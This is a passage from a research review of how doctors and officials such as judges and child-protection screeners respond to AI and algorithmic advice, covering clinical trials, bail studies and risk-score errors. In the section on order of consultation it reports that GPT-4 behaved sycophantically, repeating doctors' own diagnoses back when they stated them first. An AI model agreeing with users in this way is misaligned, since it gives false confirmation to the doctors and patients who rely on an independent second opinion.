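Doctors can ask a language model to explain or reconsider its advice, which they can't do with a drug alert. This makes language models the closest medical counterpart to an AI adviser for officials. Researchers have tested such advice mostly on short written cases, called vignettes, and only recently in clinics.

### Doctors who scored below their adviser

In the best-known study, which is now old, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). One group could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with ordinary reference works, while the other had only the reference works. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who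 had only the reference works, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

The doctors gained almost nothing from an adviser that was much better than they were. They may not have known how to prompt it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third had never used generative AI before. Or they may have got good advice and rejected it. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

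GPT-4 helped doctors more in a later trial, where they had to decide what to do next for a patient, such as which tests to order. NEJM Clinician reports that 92 doctors worked on five complex vignettes and that those with GPT-4 did significantly better. They also took longer and still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

### Deliberate errors in the advice

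In these trials the doctors saw whatever the model produced. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested what happens when some of the advice is badly wrong. Their 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

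Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The average understates the harm from one bad recommendation, because only half the vignettes had errors. If the doctors lost nothing on the other half, they lost about 28 points on each flawed vignette. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing, those who did consult it lost about 40 points on each flawed vignette.

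However, the gap can't be attributed to over-reliance alone, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same three vignettes, which presumably raised its scores. A doctor who noticed that a recommendation was flawed and worked the case out alone could still have scored lower than a doctor who had correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the missing benefit of correct advice.

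Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that any inaccurate information has this effect. A colleague's wrong note or a wrong lab result might mislead a doctor just as easily. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from another source. The errors are equally harmful either way, but the remedy depends on why they mislead doctors. Warnings about machines might help if doctors trust machines too much, but if doctors accept any plausible statement in a case file, they need better ways of checking facts from any source.

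The training evidently did not make the doctors immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, since every participant had taken it.

The doctors also had only about 12 minutes per case. The FDA's view that urgency worsens automation bias now has a little experimental support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did bring people's answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong. Automation bias was rare, at about 7%, so the study could easily have missed a change in its frequency.

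### A warning light for doubtful answers

The Pakistani team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 72 AI-trained doctors and gave them six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation, with a colored light.

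According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software set the light by the average rating. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The abstract by Qazi and colleagues gives only this overall difference, so it doesn't show whether the doctors also became less willing to accept good advice. If all six vignettes count equally, any loss on the three with good advice must have been smaller than the gain on the three with flawed advice. For example, the cues could have raised scores by 15 points where the advice was flawed and left the rest unchanged, or raised them by 25 points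 and lowered the rest by 10. The difference matters to an official because real advice is usually wrong much less than half the time. If one recommendation in ten were flawed, the first pattern would produce a gain of 1.5 points and the second a loss of 6.5.

The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted these errors rather than using ChatGPT's own mistakes, so another model had a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one and give it a green light. The trial also can't show which of the two cues helped. If it was the general reminder, doctors may stop noticing it after a few weeks, as they do with drug alerts.

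### Citations and explanations

Another remedy is to show doctors the evidence behind the advice so that they can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology. They used CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

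With advice from a language model, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had first got wrong and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases they had first got right. These rates add up to 129%, compared with the 100% expected from someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. The doctors were much better at telling good advice from bad than the lay people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues.

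Much depended on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk. But CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters saw support and on 66% of the others, so doctors who followed a well-supported wrong answer had often made a reasonable choice. There were also few wrong answers, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although the researchers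 had told them not to.

Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* reports that when Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. That experiment is a few years old, and its explanations were pictures of what the software responded to, not arguments in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats for advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning produced the most accurate diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance on the advice, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. Step-by-step reasoning gives a specialist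 more places to find a mistake than a list does, even though doctors are used to reading such lists.

An agentic model can also search the literature or run a medical calculator, and show the doctor each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the simpler GPT-4o. Three doctors reviewed 315 cases that included medical images and ranked the three answers to each by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a correct answer ranked lower as aversion.

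By that count, over-reliance was 23.9% for the agentic version and 27.4% for the version without tools, and aversion was 4.6% and 52.9% respectively. The ranking exaggerates the difference in aversion. If both versions of o3 gave the correct answer, the doctor still had to rank one below the other, and this counted as aversion. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first, and this counted as over-reliance even if the doctor would have adopted none of them. The agentic version was right in only 35% of cases, so all three answers must often have been wrong. The study is better evidence of which answers three doctors preferred than of how doctors would act on them. The doctors' most common reason for trusting the agentic version's reasoning was that it cited literature and guidelines, which fits what Chanda and colleagues found.

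### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Writing down a judgment before seeing the advice might protect doctors from deferring too easily. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters in a trial with 70 American doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticize both. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while the other wrote down an answer before consulting the AI.

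Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. Doctors without AI scored 75%, while GPT-4 alone scored 87%, with a median of about 90%.

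The 75% came from the initial answers of the doctors who assessed the case before consulting the AI, not from a separate group. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case a second time. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

The AI's advice also changed when the doctor went first. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, but the doctor's answers were in the same conversation. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

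This makes the AI's agreement much less valuable. A doctor who writes "I think this is lupus" and is told that lupus is likely may feel confirmed by a second opinion that partly repeats the first. An official who starts by describing a preferred policy could have the same experience. Both kinds of anchoring should be avoidable if the person writes down a judgment where the AI can't see it, while the AI analyzes the same facts in a separate conversation. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and newer models may be less easily swayed than the GPT-4 they used in the winter of 2024–25.

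### Graded warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2024 Penda gave the officers a button that asked a language model for feedback. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda then redesigned the tool, AI Consult, to check every visit in the background.

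AI Consult reviews the record whenever the clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green check mark means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician may read or ignore. Red means a serious problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still decides what to do.

Setting the thresholds took a lot of work. In early tests, missing details in patients' histories triggered red warnings too often. The details were in fact missing, but acting on every warning would have changed the clinic's routine too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red warnings for missing vital signs and fixed a fault in which acknowledging one warning could set off another.

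Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The share of visits in which the first draft set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that didn't set off warnings. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the tool.

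*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed up their patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly.

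Better decisions on paper did not clearly benefit patients. Most patients would have recovered anyway, and the researchers estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

The trial also shows how clinicians responded to a language model in ordinary work. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

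Under-reliance was clearly the larger problem in these clinics. The trials with planted errors had different results, but they also put doctors in a different situation. The Pakistani doctors chose to open a recommendation while they were still working out the diagnosis. The Kenyan officers received unrequested criticism of something they had just written, with a patient in the room. In earlier tests, Penda's clinicians found it awkward to go back on a plan they had already explained. Some officers may also have had good reasons for not following the advice that they didn't record.

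Another trial in live care found no sign that doctors copied a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. They take this as strong evidence against direct copying, though the result would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot entirely.

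### The case for deferring to a better AI

As the permit example showed, overruling a more accurate AI can do more harm than good. The gap in accuracy can now be very wide. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported on a study, published in Science, that compared its system MAI-DxO with a group of generalist doctors on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft AI's earlier account, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, describes the system as imitating a panel of doctors with different approaches to diagnosis.

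The study compared the AI with doctors who worked without it. To see what would happen if those doctors could overrule it, suppose that the two make their mistakes independently:

| Out of 100 cases | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the doctor is right | 6 | 9 |
| Right decisions lost if the doctor rejects 10% of good advice | 5.3 | 4.2 |
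| Share of correctable AI errors the doctor must catch to make up for this | 87% | 45% |

On the very hard cases, a doctor who wrongly rejects even one good recommendation in ten must catch nearly every AI error they could have corrected to do as well as they would by deferring. If the same cases tend to be hard for both the doctor and the AI, the doctor can correct fewer errors and the argument for deferring is stronger. The argument is weaker if the doctor is good at exactly the cases the AI gets wrong, but the doctor can never correct more than 17 cases in 100, because the AI gets only that many wrong.

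The experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a check with real decisions. In 219 of them, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. After seeing CORA's advice, the doctors were right in 141. They could tell good advice from bad, but they would have been right in 171 if they had always followed CORA. Even when they saw no supporting source, always following CORA would have made them right in 50 decisions instead of 40.

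This is a strong argument, and preferring human judgment is not enough to answer it. But it depends on knowing how often the AI is right about cases like the current one. An average of 83% applies to a new patient only if that patient resembles the cases in the test. CORA answered about 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the experiment with doctors. With a Llama 4 model, the kind used in that experiment, it got only 62% on questions from newly published case reports, which required a written answer. Some of the drop is due to the harder format, but a doctor who had seen only the first figure would have trusted CORA too much on the second set. The Pakistani doctors with flawed advice were in a worse position, because ChatGPT's general record was good but half of the advice they saw was wrong, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

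The argument also assumes that the doctor has no relevant information that the AI lacks. In a simulation, both work from the same file, but a doctor in a clinic may notice that the patient is frightened, smells of alcohol or is clearly not taking the pills listed in the record. One such fact can justify rejecting advice from a system that usually outperforms the doctor. Often the doctor could instead give the AI the new fact and ask again, provided its new answer reflects that fact and not just the doctor's opinion.

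Finally, a count of right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. An AI that makes half as many mistakes as the doctor could still do more harm if its mistakes more often lead to dangerous treatment. So a doctor might sensibly follow the AI's advice about which test to order but still check its advice before an operation.

Simulated cases can't settle these points. The cases in medical journals have been solved and usually involve unusual diseases, so they give little idea of how often an AI would wrongly diagnose rare diseases in ordinary patients. The simulation also provides accurate findings on request, whereas real patients forget things and real examinations miss things. The doctors in Microsoft's study were generalists, but a hospital would normally call in a specialist for a very hard case. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would have recovered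 sooner, as the Kenyan trial shows.

The AI's advantage also appears in real cases. In a study published in Science in April 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The patients' cases were past ones, so the model worked from records that hospital staff had written, and its answers affected nobody's care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios.

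When a kind of decision comes up often and the AI has a recent record on comparable cases, the better rule is probably to follow its advice unless one can name a specific reason not to, such as a fact missing from the file. A general feeling that the advice is wrong should count for less than most doctors would like. Where the AI has no such record, its success elsewhere is a reason to take its advice seriously, but one can't tell from that success how often the advice will be wrong.

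## Civil servants, judges and child-protection screeners given algorithmic advice

Officials who handle routine cases have had algorithmic advice for years, usually as a score or a one-line recommendation. Many American judges see one before setting bail, and in some counties screeners see one when they answer child-abuse hotlines. These officials mostly have to predict what someone will do, whereas a doctor usually diagnoses what is wrong with a patient now. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have found automation bias mainly in diagnosis and similar tasks, and the opposite tendency, ignoring an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, mainly in forecasting. Even good forecasts of human behavior are often wrong, so officials have many chances to lose faith in the algorithm.

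### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. In three Dutch experiments, participants decided which of three schoolteachers should not get a new contract. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from human experts.

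Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in three experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were all civil servants. In each experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more often than they followed the experts.

The participants may still have accepted doubtful advice. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they would have shown no automation bias even if 60% of participants had accepted the prediction whichever source it came from. The clinical studies mostly compared people given misleading advice with people given good advice or none. The Dutch result therefore fits the objection that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised about the Pakistani trial, that people may accept misleading information from any source.

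In other experiments, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) reported that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, and their trust stayed high even when the researchers told them the algorithm did no better than lay people. The Dutch participants also encountered the algorithm only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that automation bias could become more common as officials get used to such tools.

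The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency of people to follow advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs. The researchers varied whether the teacher with the poor prediction came from an ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it matched ethnic stereotypes, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. The researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the test with civil servants.

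### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal had made the civil servants wary. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and often demanded all the money back over small paperwork errors. The authority used a risk model to help choose which claims staff examined, and the model counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the third experiment took place shortly afterwards.

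The researchers also see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, with officials accepting the model's flags because they matched their own suspicions. That is plausible but hard to show, because the model itself was biased against foreigners, so unprejudiced officials who followed every flag would have harmed the same families.

Their explanation for the third experiment is reasonable too, but they had no group of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the public about discrimination, or better at guessing what the experiment was about. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal, and may protect only against the kind of bias it made famous.

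### How much a recommendation changes a judge's decision

Studies of judges provide better evidence than survey experiments because researchers can observe real decisions. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The clearest test is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county tried out the Public Safety Assessment, software that uses age and criminal record to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can either demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free until trial, or release the person on a signature. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

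*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from the trial. The percentages below come from the counts in a 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which covers 1,891 cases.

| What the software recommended | Judge decided otherwise without seeing the recommendation | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
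| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Judges overrode 48% of the harsh recommendations, which is similar to the override rates for drug alerts. Based on the comparison group, they would have agreed with 43% of the recommendations anyway. The recommendation changed the decision in only about 8 of every 100 such cases. Most studies of drug alerts have no comparison group, so the alerts they count as accepted may include many orders that doctors would have changed without a warning.

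Judges moved toward the software's advice, but the share of their decisions that were wrong was about the same with and without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature and that person then missed court or committed a crime. The researchers calculated that the county would do best to show the recommendation only for people with high scores and a warning of violence, much as hospitals might reserve pop-ups for the most severe drug alerts. Even then, the share of wrong decisions would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

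The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on outcomes either. Among people whose cases included the recommendation, 28% were arrested or charged again before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores hardly distinguished people who would miss court from those who would appear. The type of bail also made little difference to behavior, since it seems that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had paid a deposit.

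The second reason limits what any adviser could achieve. If bail changes the behavior of only one person in 20, even perfect advice about bail can prevent little crime. The Kenyan clinics had a similar problem, because most patients would have recovered whatever the clinical officer did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, decide the same cases using the same information as the risk software. Its decisions imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' did. This is weak evidence about language models as advisers to officials, because Llama 3 is far behind current models, it was given a dozen facts about each person, and no judge saw its answers.

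### The few judges who improve on the algorithm

In a larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined which judges were right to override the algorithm. They used 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). These rates are close to the 11% and 48% in Dane County.

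A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are high-risk. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 13 such failures, her disagreements with the algorithm led to two more.

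Nobody can observe how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained. The researchers used the behavior of these released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants. The other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

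These shares depend heavily on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without any assumptions about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several estimation methods, which makes the finding more credible, but the evidence is still less direct than a count of diagnoses checked by biopsy.

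The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. The court could not have identified them by override rates, which reveal little about doctors for the same reason. They had no more years on the bench than the others, whereas experience gave German radiologists some protection against wrong advice. A radiologist can learn from a biopsy, but a bail judge never finds out whether someone she detained would have come to court.

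The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others put more weight on demographic facts, including race, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant cases. After hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on release, they released fewer of the other defendants they saw. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, and it did not reduce misconduct among those they released. The skilled judges did not react this way. The less skilled judges seem to have given one vivid case more weight than the statistics.

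This study appears to contradict the one in Dane County, where the software alone did worse than the judges, partly because the two made different comparisons. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the software's advice, the software recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. A harsher rule leads to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. Their city's tool was probably also better, since they found that its scores were highly predictive. An official deciding whether to defer to a tool needs to know both how well it ranks cases and where its designers set the threshold for its recommendations.

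### When the official has other aims

Some overrides come from disagreement about the purpose of the decision. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail. Those who barely qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but judges still jailed more than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative.

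Neither crime nor the number of people in jail fell measurably. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The response to the Philadelphia hard stop also faded, but the judges had a different reason. Predictions of reoffending explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find the scores useful.

The judges departed from the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of further crime, so it raises the score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

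A researcher who measures reliance by reoffending would call many of these lenient decisions under-reliance. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old may fully accept the prediction and still give the younger defendant a shorter sentence. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Counting correct predictions can't show which result is better, because that depends on what punishment is for.

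Doctors' software is usually designed to serve the same goal they have for the patient. The goals can differ when a guideline also serves to limit costs, as in Medicare's imaging program. Officials commonly have goals that differ from their software's. Even a bail judge might want to spare a teenager from jail, although the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers got similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, so mercy toward the young probably does not explain why most overrides there did badly.

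Appeals to other aims can also hide prejudice. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was black. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, found signs that the software made judges more lenient toward women regardless of their risk and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

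This looks like selective adherence in decisions about real defendants. The evidence is less conclusive than that from the Dutch experiment, which varied only the teacher's background, because a judge may see differences between defendants with the same score that aren't visible to a researcher. Stevenson and Doleac also found no increase in racial gaps across Virginia as a whole.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

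Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of the mistakes made by the software that advises them. The screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to order an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, which the software calculates from public records on the family. If the software rates the risk that a child will be removed from home at 18 or above, the screen labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's permission to close it.

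For some time a fault made the software read certain records as zero, so some screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores it should have shown. They studied calls from January 2015 to December 2017, covering decisions made before and after the county introduced the score.

The screeners did use the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the software's rules before the county introduced it, and 71% afterwards. The share of calls they investigated hardly changed, so they were choosing different cases.

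But the screeners did not rely on the score alone. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose score the fault had lowered and about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a case that should have carried the mandatory label when its displayed score was far too low as when it was right. The visits that followed supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores of 11 to 15 were too low, and for only 15% of the other families in that range.

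Screeners were less likely to resist errors in the other direction, where a case was labelled mandatory by mistake. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. The difference shows some ability to tell good labels from bad, but screeners still accepted most of the bad ones. Some of those investigations may have been right anyway, since the recalculated score is only another prediction. Screeners also needed a supervisor's permission to override the label, which made it easier to go along with it.

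In the British mammography experiment, by contrast, readers missed far more cancers when the software had not marked them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they had learned the job before the score existed and could still hear the call and look up the family's records. But the British readers had also trained without the software, and they could see the whole image. Unlike them, the screeners had a second source that plainly contradicted the score. They could easily read about earlier investigations in a family's file, while even experts are unsure about a faint shadow on a mammogram.

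The screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. If they decided from the call and the file and used the score only to settle doubtful cases, they would have corrected for the error anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test this because they worked from past records. They also could not tell whether screeners hired after 2016, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

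Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills have since tested a similar tool in a field experiment that randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see its score. They report that fewer children suffered injuries when workers had access to the tool. Because the experiment randomized access and measured harm to children, it is stronger evidence that such a tool can help than the Allegheny study, which mainly shows how staff cope when a tool fails.

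In June 2017, the software that advised American immigration officers on whether to detain people stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though many more people now received one. Supervisors then offset some of this increase by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers may have trusted the tool too much, but they may also have taken the change as an order from above. An official's employer often chooses the tool and sets its thresholds, so following the tool's advice can be a way of obeying the employer.

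### Advice as protection from blame

Judges can also use a recommendation to deflect blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the state added recommendations to risk predictions that judges already had. Judges changed their decisions although the predictions were the same. Albright estimates that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, and suggests that it made mistakes less risky for judges, who could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. A recommendation is also simpler to read than a risk rating, which might explain part of the effect.

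Virginia's experience with sex offenders fits this explanation. The state introduced a risk score for them that could only justify longer sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said the consequences for them are far worse when they release someone who reoffends than when they jail someone who would not have. A low score may have given them the confidence to be lenient. Stevenson and Doleac offer this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

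Doctors also worry about blame, but in the drug-alert research the fear of liability mostly affected software companies. Elected judges take a personal risk when they override a recommendation to detain, but usually not when they override a recommendation to release.

Officials might use advice better if they had to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test whether accountability also reduces selective adherence. Their design repeats the Dutch experiment, but some participants, chosen at random, know before they decide that they will have to answer for their choice.

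Elections are a cruder way to hold judges to account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without making them better at choosing when to follow it. Having to explain their reasoning to a colleague might work better, because a colleague can ask why the advice was right in a particular case, while voters mostly hear about released defendants who commit crimes.

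### Foot-dragging and gaming

Police and court staff have also resisted algorithms in ways that a log of overrides would not record. In 2021, the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin compared their fieldwork in police departments and criminal courts and found that staff dragged their feet, gamed the inputs or openly criticized the tools.

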